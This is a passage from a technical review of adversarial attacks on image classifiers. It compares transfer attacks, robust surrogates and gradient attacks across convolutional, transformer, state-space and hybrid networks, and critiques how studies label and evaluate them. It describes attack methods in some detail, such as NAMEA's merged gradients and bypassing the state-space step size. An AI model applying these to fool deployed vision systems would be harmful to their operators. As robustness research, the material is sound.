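- One rival method has identical scores on five of the six targets for two different surrogates, which is almost certainly a copying error.

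JAD's best-known results, with success above 95% on every ImageNet target, come from tests in which the attack queried the target and kept adjusting the image until the target misclassified it, so they don't measure transfer. Li and colleagues also state a theorem that perturbations guided by both networks transfer better than those guided by only one. Its proof assumes that the regions both networks attend to are also the regions where both are vulnerable, which an experiment would have to show.

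### Robust networks as surrogates

The attacker can also change the surrogate. DRA, the strongest attack on the defended network in the table above, fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images of each class, a distribution that does not depend on any one network. Awad and colleagues tested a simpler change, using an adversarially trained network as the surrogate.

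They trained 36 architectures with a low-compute form of adversarial training at 2/255 and compared them with undefended versions. The transfer test used four small surrogates, three convolutional and one transformer (ViT-Tiny), and eight larger targets, each in an undefended and a robust version. They used a momentum attack with integrated gradients, which at each step averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and multiplies the average by the pixel values. It ran at 16/255 on 2,000 images. Sorting their full results by family gives the targets' remaining accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

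| Surrogate → target | Pairs | Undefended → undefended | Robust → undefended | Undefended → robust | Robust → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 21 | 27.3 | 22.2 | 46.7 | 9.0 |
| Convolutional → transformer | 3 | 52.4 | 34.7 | 54.9 | 19.3 |
| Transformer → convolutional | 7 | 41.1 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 23.8 |
| Transformer → transformer | 1 | 33.9 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 6.9 |
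| All pairs | 32 | 32.9 | 26.6 | 48.1 | 13.2 |

On unaltered images, the undefended targets average 78.3% accuracy and the robust ones 64.3%. Against undefended targets, a robust surrogate is only 6.3 points better on average than one without adversarial training. The advantage is largest, at almost 18 points, when convolutional networks are used to attack the transformer, which suggests that robust training makes perturbations less specific to one architecture family. The advantage disappears when the two networks are closely related. ViT-Tiny is better at attacking the larger ViT-B/16 without adversarial training, and so is DenseNet-121 at attacking DenseNet-201.

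Awad and colleagues attribute the result to the features the networks use. They mapped which pixels influenced a DenseNet-121's prediction for an ostrich picture. The undefended version relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the robust version relied on the head, body and legs. Other networks also need those parts to recognise an ostrich, so a perturbation that disrupts them should transfer. The explanation is plausible and agrees with the evidence on low frequencies, but it rests on a few example pictures rather than a measurement across the 36 networks.

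The results also suggest that architecture does not explain every drop in transfer. Under attacks transferred from an undefended MobileNetV2, the undefended ViT-B/16 kept 60.35% accuracy, exactly the same as EfficientNetV2-L, a large convolutional network with nearly the same clean accuracy. Transformers may appear more resistant at least partly because they are larger and better trained than the convolutional networks in the same comparison.

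The data support a narrower concern than the one Awad and colleagues raise, which is that each published robust network endangers everyone by giving attackers a better surrogate. The attack perturbations were eight times larger than those used in training, and a direct PGD attack at only 5/255 leaves these robust networks with at most 13% accuracy. Networks trained at 4/255 or 8/255 might behave differently, and one small transformer surrogate and one transformer target are too few to show how the effect varies across transformers.

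The choice of surrogate clearly matters for testing a defence, though. With undefended surrogates, the robust targets kept 48.1% accuracy out of a possible 64.3%, which looks like good resistance to transfer. With robust surrogates and the same attack, budget and images, they kept 13.2%.

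## What counts as a mixed architecture

Many newer vision systems combine convolution, attention and state-space scanning. Researchers call several different combinations "hybrid", and an attacker has to approach each one differently. The word also covers mixtures unrelated to layers, as when Cools and colleagues describe CLIP as a multimodal hybrid because it trains an image encoder and a text encoder together.

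### One network, several networks or a pipeline

A hybrid network contains different types of layers but has one set of weights and is trained as a whole. A white-box attacker treats it like any other network, computing a single gradient by backpropagating through every layer. An attacker without the weights needs a surrogate model whose perturbations transfer to the hybrid.

A cross-architecture ensemble runs separate networks on the same image and merges their predictions. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) gives the example of a ViT paired with BiT, a large pre-trained ResNet. The attacker has to fool the combined system with a single perturbation within one budget. If the system averages the networks' scores, a high score for a wrong label from one network may be enough to fool it. If the system accepts a label only when both networks predict it, the attacker has to make both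 predict the same wrong label. The review argues that a single perturbation is unlikely to fool both architectures. That argument applies to attackers who don't have the weights, and it depends on attacks transferring poorly between convolutional networks and transformers. Newer attacks transfer better.

In a pipeline, networks of different types do different jobs. A convolutional detector might find the people in a picture, and a transformer might then identify each one. An attacker can go unrecognised by fooling either network, but to pass as another person they must fool the identifier while still being found by the detector. The steps between the networks, such as cropping the picture around a detected person, can interrupt the gradient, so a white-box attacker may have to approximate those steps. Cools and colleagues raise the possibility of such mixed pipelines and suggest developing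 attacks that target both types of network.

Some designs are close to the boundary between these categories. DETR, an object detector, is a hybrid network, although it resembles a pipeline in passing the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. The convolutional part passes on features instead of a finished decision, and the designers train both parts together. Conformer resembles an ensemble because it has a convolutional branch and a transformer branch, each with its own classifier, but the branches exchange features, so an attacker can't treat them as two independent networks.

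### Where the layer types meet

*A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (2023) lists eight ways to combine convolution and attention. The main difference for an attacker is whether the convolution and attention layers are in different stages, in the same block, or joined only at the input.

Hatamizadeh and Kautz (2024), in *MambaVision*, describe a four-stage network whose layer types vary by stage. Two 3×3 convolutions first reduce a 224-pixel image to a 56 by 56 grid. The first two stages use only convolution, on grids of 56 by 56 and 28 by 28. The last two use Mamba layers followed by attention, on grids of 14 by 14 and 7 by 7. In the smallest model, the third stage has four Mamba blocks and then four attention blocks, and the fourth stage has two of each. A perturbation therefore passes through many convolutions before it can influence any attention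 weight.

Hatamizadeh and Kautz also tried other orders, all with 31.8 million parameters. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 82.3% with attention in the second half of each stage, 81.5% with attention in the first half, and 81.4% or 81.6% when the two types alternated. They did not attack any of these versions, so the effect of order on robustness is unknown.

It is hard to attribute a weakness to one layer type because the attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks in the same stage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, demonstrated the problem without attacks. They replaced the output of one block with its average over 256 images and measured the loss of accuracy. They then disturbed the same block by the same amount but shuffled the disturbance across its channels. Averaged over the blocks of the smallest MambaVision,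 the two losses differed by less than 0.05 percentage points, so the damage came mostly from the size and position of the disturbance. The attention positions were several times more sensitive than the Mamba positions to a disturbance of a given size, but this could be because they are deeper in the network.

Testing blocks one at a time also misses part of their effect. Removing all the blocks of one type caused 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the losses from removing each block separately, added together. A study that attributes a hybrid's adversarial weakness to its attention layers would need to control for depth in a similar way and test the layers as a group.

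MaxViT mixes convolution and attention inside a single block, which it repeats throughout the network. Each block applies a convolution, then attention within small square windows of the feature map, then attention among widely spaced positions. Unlike MambaVision, MaxViT has no purely convolutional stages, so attention acts on a perturbation from the first stage.

*A2Mamba* (Lou, Fu and Yu, 2025) combines the operations more tightly. Its block applies a 3×3 convolution and then splits the channels in half. One half uses attention among neighbouring positions, and the other among regularly spaced distant ones. The block joins the halves, runs a state-space scan over the result, and uses the same attention weights again to mix the scan's hidden states. An attacker who changes those weights therefore affects the computation at two points. The paper's accuracy tests do not measure whether this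 makes the network easier to attack.

**A convolutional stem.** A stem is the part of the network that turns pixels into tokens. LeViT uses four convolutional layers before its attention layers. The hybrid that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built uses most or all of a ResNet-50 as its stem. They took features from either the ResNet's last stage, which gives 49 tokens for a 224-pixel image, or an extended third stage, which gives 196. Both LeViT and this hybrid can be called transformers with a convolutional stem, but the hybrid has much more convolution before its attention layers.

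A stem also breaks the one-to-one match between grid squares and tokens that attacks such as Patch-Fool rely on. In MambaVision, each position on the first grid depends on a 7 by 7 pixel area, and neighbouring areas start four pixels apart, so they overlap by three.

### Borderline networks

From here on, "hybrid network" means a single network, trained as a whole, that uses at least two of convolution, attention and state-space scanning to carry information between positions in the image. The definition depends on what the layers compute, not on the training method or what inspired the design.

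The original ViT is hard to classify because its first layer can count as a convolution. Shao and colleagues describe it as one, with filters 16 pixels wide that move 16 pixels at a time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the same calculation as a linear projection of each patch and call the model a pure transformer. Both descriptions are correct. But because the filters never overlap, the layer only combines the 768 values within each patch. ViT is a transformer because attention does all the mixing between patches.

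Swin's attention windows restrict each layer to a neighbourhood, as convolution does. The windows shift in alternate layers so that information can cross their borders. But Swin computes its attention weights from the image, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image. It is therefore a transformer, even though it resembled convolutional networks in several of the attack results above.

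ConvNeXt is a ResNet modified to follow transformer practice, with larger filters, a first layer that cuts the image into patches, GELU and layer normalisation. It has no attention, so it is a convolutional network.

DeiT has the same layers as ViT, and its distilled version adds a token for learning from the convolutional network it is trained to imitate, called the teacher. Distillation changed which perturbations worked best on DeiT-S, but the finished network is still a transformer because it contains no convolution between patches.

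A single layer that only cuts the image into patches or shrinks the grid between stages does not count as a second kind of mixing, but a stack of overlapping convolutions does. This makes some familiar models hybrids, including the ViT that Singh, Croce and Hein improved by replacing its patch layer with a short stack of convolutions, although they treat it as a ViT. The small convolution inside the standard Mamba block does not count either, because otherwise VMamba and nearly every other state-space vision network would be a hybrid.

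### The same networks under different labels

Studies of robustness and transfer define mixed architectures differently. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2023) defines a hybrid as a model that combines the strengths of convolutional networks and transformers "either architecturally or during training". Its hybrids are DeiT, Swin and ConViT, a transformer whose attention layers have a built-in bias towards nearby patches. The abstract describes hybrids as an ensemble of a transformer and a convolutional network, but none of the three is an ensemble. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025), a study of transfer attacks, sorts 41 networks into convolutional, transformer, and "hybrid or efficient" groups.

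| Network | Convolutional | Transformer | Hybrid | What mixes positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | – | Wang and colleagues; Hatamizadeh and Kautz; Nakka and Alahi; Lou and colleagues | Shao and colleagues; Li and colleagues (2023) | attention |
| DeiT | – | Shao and colleagues; Hatamizadeh and Kautz; Nakka and Alahi | Li and colleagues (2023) | attention |
| Visformer | – | Wang and colleagues | Hatamizadeh and Kautz; Nakka and Alahi | convolution, then attention |
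| ConvNeXt | Shao and colleagues; Hatamizadeh and Kautz; Lou and colleagues | – | Nakka and Alahi | convolution |

The studies disagree most clearly on how to classify Swin and Visformer. Wang and colleagues list both as vision transformers, but Visformer uses convolutional blocks early and attention only in its last two stages. Swin has no such blocks, yet two of the other studies call it a hybrid. Shao and colleagues use "hybrid" for a ViT combined with any other design idea, including shifted windows.

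Li and colleagues may be wrong to label DeiT a hybrid, even by their own definition. The version of DeiT-B trained with a teacher has an extra token and a second output layer, which together add about 0.8 million parameters. Li and colleagues list 86.6 million parameters for both DeiT and their ViT, which suggests that they used the version trained without a teacher. If so, the two models have identical layers and differ only in training.

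### Averages for "hybrids"

Li and colleagues report that hybrids fall between transformers and convolutional networks. One of their scores measures how easily attacks computed on the other networks fool a given network, so a lower score means more resistance. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.30 for ViT, 0.60 on average for the three hybrids and 0.96 for two ResNets. All three hybrids are transformers under the definition above, so the intermediate category disappears, leaving four transformers with an average score of about 0.53. ViT still differs from the other three transformers, and the difference could come from their design or their training.

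Moving one network to another category can also change the averages considerably, even though the individual results stay the same. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, the four networks that Shao and colleagues call hybrids have an average robust accuracy of 17.3%. Without Swin, the average is 20.5%. Counting Swin with the three standard ViTs instead lowers their average from 44.8% to 35.6%.

Sorting networks more carefully doesn't solve the whole problem, as Nakka and Alahi's results show. They computed perturbations on VGG-16 and counted how often these changed another network's prediction. The average rate was 84.0% for the convolutional group, 25.0% for the transformers and 53.6% for the 18 networks in the "hybrid or efficient" group. That last group includes three convolutional networks (ConvNeXt, ConvMixer and EfficientNet), MLP-Mixer and CrossViT, which combines two transformer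 branches. Removing these five raises the average only to 54.3%.

The remaining networks still range from 22.9% for MaxViT to 92.1% for MobileViT, both of which combine convolution and attention. MaxViT resisted the attack about as well as the average transformer, while MobileViT was easier to fool than the average convolutional network. The two also differ in size and training, so their results do not isolate the effect of how they mix layers. The 54% average is far from both results, and a different selection of hybrids could have produced a very different average.

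## Attacks on networks that mix convolution, attention and state-space layers

In experiments so far, gradient attacks work on hybrids, as expected from results on single-type networks, because convolution, attention and state-space scanning are all differentiable. However, evaluators can easily run these attacks too weakly. Two other expectations from single-type networks hold for some hybrids and fail for others. One is that a hybrid's robustness falls between that of a purely convolutional network and that of a pure transformer. The other is that perturbations computed on either type transfer to the hybrid, since it shares layers with both.

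### Gradient attacks at small and large budgets

Shao and colleagues attacked two designs that process the image before the main transformer blocks. ViT-B/16-Res passes the image through a ResNet-50 and feeds the resulting features to a ViT-B/16. T2T-ViT merges neighbouring tokens over several rounds, which makes it a borderline hybrid because the merging does much the same job as a convolutional stem. None of these networks had adversarial training, and AutoAttack with a budget of 0.01 cut their accuracy to 0.0%. Malik and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 on MambaVision and a range of single-type networks, and accuracy fell almost to zero on nearly all of them.

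At smaller budgets, the result depends heavily on the gradient attack used. The figures are percentages from Shao and colleagues at a budget of 0.001.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | Gap between the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 9.1 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 45.5 | 27.7 | 17.8 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 47.7 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 37.1 | 12.9 | 24.2 |
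| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 15.0 |

Putting a ResNet in front of the ViT seems to lower robust accuracy by only 3.4 points under PGD, but it lowers it by 12.1 points under AutoAttack. T2T-ViT-24 has about the same accuracy as ViT-B/16 under PGD but about half as much under AutoAttack. AutoAttack could be stronger because of its adaptive step size, its DLR loss or the gradient-free Square Attack, and only Square Attack's success would suggest gradient masking.

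### The step size in a state-space layer

In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) compared VMamba, a state-space network, with Swin, which has a similar staged layout and clean accuracy. They attacked undefended ImageNet models at 1/255, with FGSM and with five PGD steps of 0.5/255, and measured robust accuracy in percent.

| Size | VMamba, FGSM | Swin, FGSM | VMamba, PGD | Swin, PGD |
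|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 48.6 | 33.8 | 28.3 | 7.3 |
| Small | 53.4 | 45.9 | 34.5 | 18.3 |
| Base | 53.9 | 49.8 | 33.8 | 21.6 |

VMamba leads at every size, and Du and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than transformers, but another of their experiments weakens that conclusion. A Mamba layer computes B (what enters its memory), C (what it reads out) and the step size Δ (how fast the memory fades) from each token, while A is the same for every image. Du and colleagues repeated the PGD attack while blocking the gradient through one of these parameters at a time.

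| Gradient blocked | VMamba-Tiny | VMamba-Small | VMamba-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.3 | 34.5 | 33.8 |
| A | 28.3 | 34.5 | 33.8 |
| B | 32.7 | 45.6 | 41.8 |
| C | 29.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Δ | 31.9 | 27.8 | 23.2 |

Blocking B weakens the attack, as expected when an attacker loses information. Blocking Δ strengthens the attack on the two larger models. The better explanation is that the gradient through Δ misleads PGD, so an attacker who ignores it finds adversarial examples that PGD with the full gradient misses. Du and colleagues instead conclude that Δ defends the network. Given the stronger attack, VMamba-Base has a robust accuracy of at most 23.2% at this budget, and its lead over Swin-Base shrinks from 12.2 points to 1.6. VMamba-Small's lead shrinks from 16.2 points to 9.5.

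However, Swin was not tested with a strengthened attack. Five PGD steps are few, and in tests by Shao and colleagues, even 40 steps made a Swin model look much more robust than it was. A fair ranking of VMamba and Swin would need the strongest available attack on each.

The equations suggest a plausible but unmeasured way that Δ could make an attack's gradients unreliable. The memory keeps a share exp(ΔA) of its content at each step. Suppose A is −1 for one memory value and Δ is 0.1 at each of 14 tokens, the length of one row of patches. The layer then keeps exp(−1.4), or 25%, of that value across the row. If Δ doubles to 0.2, it keeps 6%. Linear extrapolation from the gradient at Δ = 0.1 instead gives a drop of 35 points, to −10%, which is impossible. A first-order attack that relies on this gradient can badly misjudge the effect of its next step.

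Du and colleagues also suggest that PGD has trouble estimating the gradient of A, since blocking that gradient did not change the attack. But the network does not compute A from the image, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels has no term for changes in A, and blocking A's gradient could not have changed the attack.

Kousar and Zia give a reason to think the same trick would work on MambaVision. They replaced Δ in all six Mamba blocks of the smallest model with a fixed value for each position, the same for every image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.15 points, compared with 0.79 points when they fixed Δ, B and C together and 3.90 points when they removed the Mamba blocks' output. An attacker could therefore treat Δ as a constant when computing gradients and still stay close to the real network, much as BPDA replaces a step that is hard to differentiate with a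 smooth approximation. Kousar and Zia did not run attacks, so it is not yet known how much this would help an attacker.

### One altered square

Du and colleagues also ran Patch-Fool, which can change the pixels in a few 16 by 16 squares by any amount, on 2,500 images. They picked the squares at random rather than by attention score. With one square altered, VMamba-Tiny kept 50.7% accuracy, Swin-Tiny 40.3% and DeiT-S, a plain transformer, 6.6%. With four squares altered, the figures were 11.5%, 2.2% and 0.0%.

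A VMamba layer can carry information across the whole image, as a plain transformer layer can, but attacking a single square of the image did far less damage to VMamba than to the transformer. This fits Gu and colleagues' explanation that attention is vulnerable because its softmax lets one token take most of the weight. Carrying information that far doesn't seem to be enough to make a model this vulnerable.

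Du and colleagues attacked each of the 196 positions in turn on 500 images. VMamba-Tiny was most vulnerable near the centre, while Swin-Tiny showed no clear pattern. They suggest that VMamba's scan finishes at the centre, but its four scans run along rows and columns from one end of the image to the other and reach the centre halfway through. A simpler explanation is that a token in the middle is never more than about half a scan away from any other token. ImageNet photographs also tend to have their subject in the middle, which could contribute, though Swin-Tiny was tested on the same photographs.

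### A convolutional front end

Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, the accuracy of ViT-B/16-Res falls between those of the convolutional and transformer models it combines. To find the source of the weakness, Shao and colleagues computed ordinary PGD perturbations and removed either their high or low frequencies before adding them to the image. The table shows percent accuracy at a budget of 0.01.

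| Network | Clean accuracy | Only low frequencies kept | Only high frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 8.2 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

ViT-B/16-Res behaves almost like a ResNet against high-frequency perturbations, but holds up better than either the ViT or the ResNet against low-frequency ones. The low-frequency results are weak evidence of robustness, because Shao and colleagues filtered a finished perturbation instead of searching for the most damaging low-frequency one. They do show that an ordinary attack on this hybrid does most of its damage through high frequencies.

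Shao and colleagues attribute the result to the features the front end learns. Convolution is good at picking up edges and fine patterns, which predict the label on ordinary images but are easy to disturb with a small perturbation.

Singh, Croce and Hein found the opposite effect in adversarially trained networks, where replacing a ViT's patch layer with a short stack of convolutions improved robustness. The two results are compatible because the studies differ in training, attack budget and amount of convolution.

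Ordinary training rewards any features that predict the label, even fragile ones. Adversarial training penalises features that an attacker can flip within the budget, so the front end is less likely to learn them. Chen and colleagues found a related change in convolutional networks, whose weakness shifted from high frequencies towards lower ones under adversarial training. Without the fragile features, the front end may still be useful because it has more layers for turning noisy pixels into stable tokens.

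Whether the effect is positive or negative also depends on the attack budget, even for the same two undefended networks. ViT-B/16-Res is 8.3 points ahead of ViT-B/16 with no attack, 12.1 points behind at a budget of 0.001 and 4.5 points behind at 0.003. At 0.01, both are at zero. Singh and colleagues measured robustness at 4/255, almost 16 times the budget at which Shao and colleagues found their largest gap.

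The front ends also differ. A full ResNet-50 extracts many of the features needed for classification before the transformer layers, whereas a few convolutions only prepare the tokens. A cleaner test would be to train one ViT with and without the same convolutional stem, using both standard and adversarial training, and attack all four networks at several perturbation budgets.

A hybrid can also be less robust than both a convolutional network and a transformer. Shao and colleagues certified the hybrid T2T-ViT-14 with randomized smoothing. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, they certified 40.4% of its predictions, compared with 45.8% for ResNet-50 and 63.5% for DeiT-S. At a radius of 0.5, they certified 30.4%, which was between 26.8% for ResNet-50 and 44.8% for DeiT-S.

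### Forty pretrained backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested adversarially trained hybrids on a larger scale. It adapted 40 pretrained backbones (networks already trained on a large image collection) to six small datasets: general objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite pictures. The backbones cover 19 architectures, each labeled convolutional, attention-based or hybrid, and have 5 to 90 million parameters.

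The researchers fine-tuned every backbone with two losses, standard adversarial training and TRADES, and three protocols: updating all the weights for 50 epochs, all the weights for 5 epochs, or only the final layer for 50 epochs. This produced 1,440 classifiers, all trained against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The researchers then measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur and snow, and under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. These five measurements per classifier make 7,200 in total.

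The table shows the three highest-ranked entries in each size class after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. The percentages are accuracy averaged over all 30 combinations of dataset and test, calculated from the study's summed scores. The study ranks entries by their position in each combination, so their order can differ slightly from that of the averages.

| Size | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
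| 80–90 million parameters | ConvNeXt-B, 66.0% | CoAtNet-2, 62.5% | CoAtNet-2 with other pre-training, 62.9% |
| 25–30 million | ConvNeXt-T, 55.0% | ConvNeXt-T with other pre-training, 52.0% | ConvNeXt-T with a third kind, 50.2% |
| 5–10 million | CoaT-Tiny, 52.8% | EdgeNeXt-S, 48.9% | EdgeNeXt-S with the other loss, 42.9% |

ConvNeXt is convolutional, and CoAtNet and CoaT are hybrids. Among the large networks, the convolutional network did best, followed by the hybrids and then the transformers. Shao and colleagues found the reverse order in undefended networks. A convolutional network also had the best result on each of the six datasets. In the smallest class, the hybrids did better than the convolutional networks instead of falling between them and the transformers.

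That result for small networks may be stronger than it looks, because hybrids take the top three places in the smallest class if EdgeNeXt counts as one. The study lists EdgeNeXt as convolutional but discusses its score as a success for hybrids, and EdgeNeXt's designers describe it as combining a convolutional network with a transformer.

Two of the five tests in the averages involve no attacker, so a network could gain several places through better clean accuracy. The choice of loss also matters, because TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid networks but made no difference on average to transformers.

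The study also calls hybrids promising because their results were the most consistent. The researchers measured how closely the rankings of networks under one kind of perturbation matched their rankings under another. The average correlation was 0.87 for hybrids, 0.82 for transformers and 0.74 for convolutional networks. But the study lists only four hybrid architectures, ranging from under 10 million to over 80 million parameters. If the large ones do better than the small ones under every kind of perturbation, the correlation will be high whether or not mixing layers helps.

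### MambaVision outside the range of its parts

Malik and colleagues tested MambaVision, VMamba, Swin, ViT and ConvNeXt at three sizes. Under a single FGSM step at 8/255, the tiny MambaVision kept 46.2% accuracy, ahead of VMamba (42.9%), ConvNeXt (36.4%), Swin (28.9%) and ViT (2.3%). MambaVision also led among the small models, with 53.4%, but Swin led among the base models. PGD at the same budget reduced nearly every model's accuracy to almost zero, so the FGSM results don't show that MambaVision is robust. A high FGSM score mostly shows that one large step in the direction of the first gradient failed to fool the model.

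The results for natural corruptions don't depend on the quality of an attack. In these results, MambaVision's error is sometimes higher than that of every single-type network and sometimes lower than that of all of them. The errors are for the small version of each network and are relative to ResNet-50, which scores 100.

| Corruption | MambaVision | VMamba | Swin | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
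| Gaussian noise | 110 | 38 | 60 | 67 | 51 |
| Fog | 46 | 65 | 87 | 120 | 86 |

MambaVision performs worst of the five models under noise and best in fog, and the base models show the same pattern. Noise and fog are not attacks, but these results contradict the assumption that a hybrid averages the behaviour of its parts. MambaVision has its own training recipe and convolutional stages, and either could explain its sensitivity to noise.

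Malik and colleagues also adversarially fine-tuned transformers and state-space networks with TRADES at 8/255 and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes at full resolution, the tiny state-space model did best and the tiny ViT worst. On the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, the ViTs did better than the state-space models. Such small images give a network far fewer patches to scan, so results on one image size may not carry over to another.

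### Transfer from single-type networks into MambaVision

Malik and colleagues ran FGSM at 8/255 on every model and tested the resulting images on every other model. The figures are the percent accuracy that VMamba and MambaVision kept, averaged over the sizes of each network, so a lower figure means better transfer. The rows for VMamba and MambaVision leave out results where the surrogate was also the target.

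| Surrogate | VMamba as target | MambaVision as target |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| MambaVision | 78.2 | 74.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| Swin | 77.6 | 80.0 |
| ViT | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Accuracy before the attack was probably about 97%. ViT-B normally labels 84.4% of the ImageNet test images correctly, but it labeled 89.1% of these images correctly even after an attack crafted on ResNet-50, so they must be easier than the full set.

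Attacks from ConvNeXt and VMamba transferred to MambaVision about as well as attacks from other sizes of MambaVision did. Attacks from ViT transferred less well, although half of MambaVision's later blocks use attention. Attacks from ResNet-50 transferred no better than those from ViT, so sharing convolution with the target is not enough for strong transfer either. ConvNeXt and MambaVision are both recent designs with several stages, and that similarity may matter more than the type of layer. These results come from a single-step attack, and stronger transfer methods could change the order.

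### Transfer from VGG-16 into 18 networks

Nakka and Alahi tested transfer to many more hybrids with NAT, an attack that trains image generators on VGG-16. Earlier generators learned to change a whole internal layer of VGG-16 as much as possible. Nakka and Alahi found that one such generator left 83% of the layer's 512 channels nearly unchanged and concentrated on a few that respond to circular patterns. NAT instead trains a separate generator for each channel. They briefly trained all 512 generators, then fully trained the 40 that transferred best to another convolutional network, DenseNet-121. The perturbation budget was 10/255.

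NAT's average rate of 53.6% on their "hybrid or efficient" group compares with 35.4% for the best earlier generator. If the attacker could try ten generators and needed only one to succeed, the rate rose to 74.1%. The individual hybrids differ widely:

| Network | Arrangement | One image | Ten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT | convolution early, attention in later stages | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| Visformer | convolution early, attention in the last two stages | 71.1% | 91.3% |
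| LeViT | four convolutions, then attention | 67.5% | 87.9% |
| Conformer | convolution and attention in parallel branches | 47.7% | 73.3% |
| MaxViT | convolution and attention in every block | 22.9% | 39.8% |

The networks that apply convolution before any attention were the easiest to fool from a convolutional surrogate. This is plausible because a perturbation that disrupts early convolutional features damages everything the attention layers receive. But five networks that differ in size and training are too few to establish this as a rule. ConvNeXt, which has no attention, had a rate of 70.9%, close to Visformer's. VGG-16 is an old design, so age may again be part of the explanation.

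### Merging gradients from both families

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can compute gradients on both convolutional networks and transformers. The simplest method averages the losses of several surrogate models, but gradients from the two kinds of network often point in different directions, and averaging can cancel the useful parts. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, designed the NAMEA attack to keep the useful parts of both.

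NAMEA uses the fact that convolutional networks and transformers rely on different parts of an image, so the parts that one family makes little use of are often useful to the other. "Attention" here means a heat map of the regions that most support a network's prediction, which researchers can compute for convolutional networks too. When Zou and colleagues covered the regions most important to ResNet-18, convolutional networks lost up to 30% of their accuracy and transformers less than 10%.

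The surrogates are two small transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T, and two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. Each of the attack's ten steps has three parts:

1. Starting from the current image, NAMEA takes 16 small gradient steps, each on one randomly chosen surrogate. It keeps the last gradient, g₁.
2. It starts again from the same image and takes another 16 steps. Before each one, it covers the regions most important to the chosen surrogate with random noise, so the gradient has to come from the rest of the image. It keeps the last of these gradients, g₂.
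3. It adds the two gradients and moves the image by the sign of the sum.

In symbols, the merged gradient is

g = g₁ + g₂ ⊙ M̄

where M̄ is 0 in the important regions and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask keeps g₂ from interfering with g₁ where g₁ matters most. For the second set of gradients, NAMEA also strengthens the middle layers of the convolutional surrogates and weakens small, noisy channels in the transformers. Removing the second set of steps lowered the average success rate by 9.2 points, removing the first set lowered it by 7.4, and removing the scaling lowered it by 2.

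Zou and colleagues list Visformer and LeViT among their transformer targets, but both contain enough convolution to count as hybrids. Moving them into their own columns gives the following success rates, in percent, at 8/255. The stronger attack adds momentum and random resizing to the plain attack.

| Attack | Visformer | LeViT | Seven transformers | Eight convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
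| Averaged surrogates, plain | 17.2 | 17.9 | 21.1 | 27.6 |
| NAMEA, plain | 38.0 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 51.0 |
| Averaged surrogates, stronger | 50.5 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 63.5 |
| NAMEA, stronger | 77.8 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 83.7 |

Under the plain attacks, both hybrids were harder to fool than the average network of either family. When momentum and resizing were added, they fell between the two family averages. Networks within each family differed from one another by much more than this. Under the strongest attack, the attack success rate was 54.1% for Swin-B and 89.2% for TNT-S, both transformers. Zou and colleagues report that NAMEA also outperformed the attacks it was compared with on a separate group of six networks that they label hybrid.

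NAMEA needs at least 320 gradient computations per image, compared with 40 for ten steps of simple averaging over four surrogates. Some of its rivals also use inner loops, and NAMEA still outperformed SMER, the strongest rival under the strongest attack, by 7.2 points on Visformer and 5.1 on LeViT.

All these studies used attacks designed for other networks. An attack could instead be built around a hybrid's own structure, for example by blocking the gradient through Δ in the state-space blocks. It could also discard the gradient through the attention weights, as Pay No Attention does on transformer surrogates, and leave the gradients through the convolutional layers unchanged.

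### Blaming one type of block

An evaluator who breaks a mixed network will want to know which layers failed. Shao and colleagues argue that transformer blocks make a mixed network more robust, because T2T-ViT-24 kept 20.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and T2T-ViT-14 only 12.9%. But T2T-ViT-24 also has tokens a third wider and 64 million parameters instead of 22 million. Size alone does not reliably help, since ViT-S/16 is more robust than the larger ViT-B/16, but the T2T-ViT comparison can't show which of the changes did.

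Kousar and Zia's shuffled control shows how such a conclusion can be wrong for whole groups of blocks. Replacing the outputs of all six attention blocks in the smallest MambaVision with their averages lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 20.6 points, while doing the same to the six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.9 points. Attention therefore seems to matter about five times as much.

Shuffled disturbances of the same size lowered accuracy by 7.8 points at the attention blocks and 1.8 points at the Mamba blocks, so more than a third of the damage in each case did not require losing meaningful content. The remaining 12.8 and 2.1 points depend on what the blocks compute, but the comparison still does not separate the effect of block type from that of depth.

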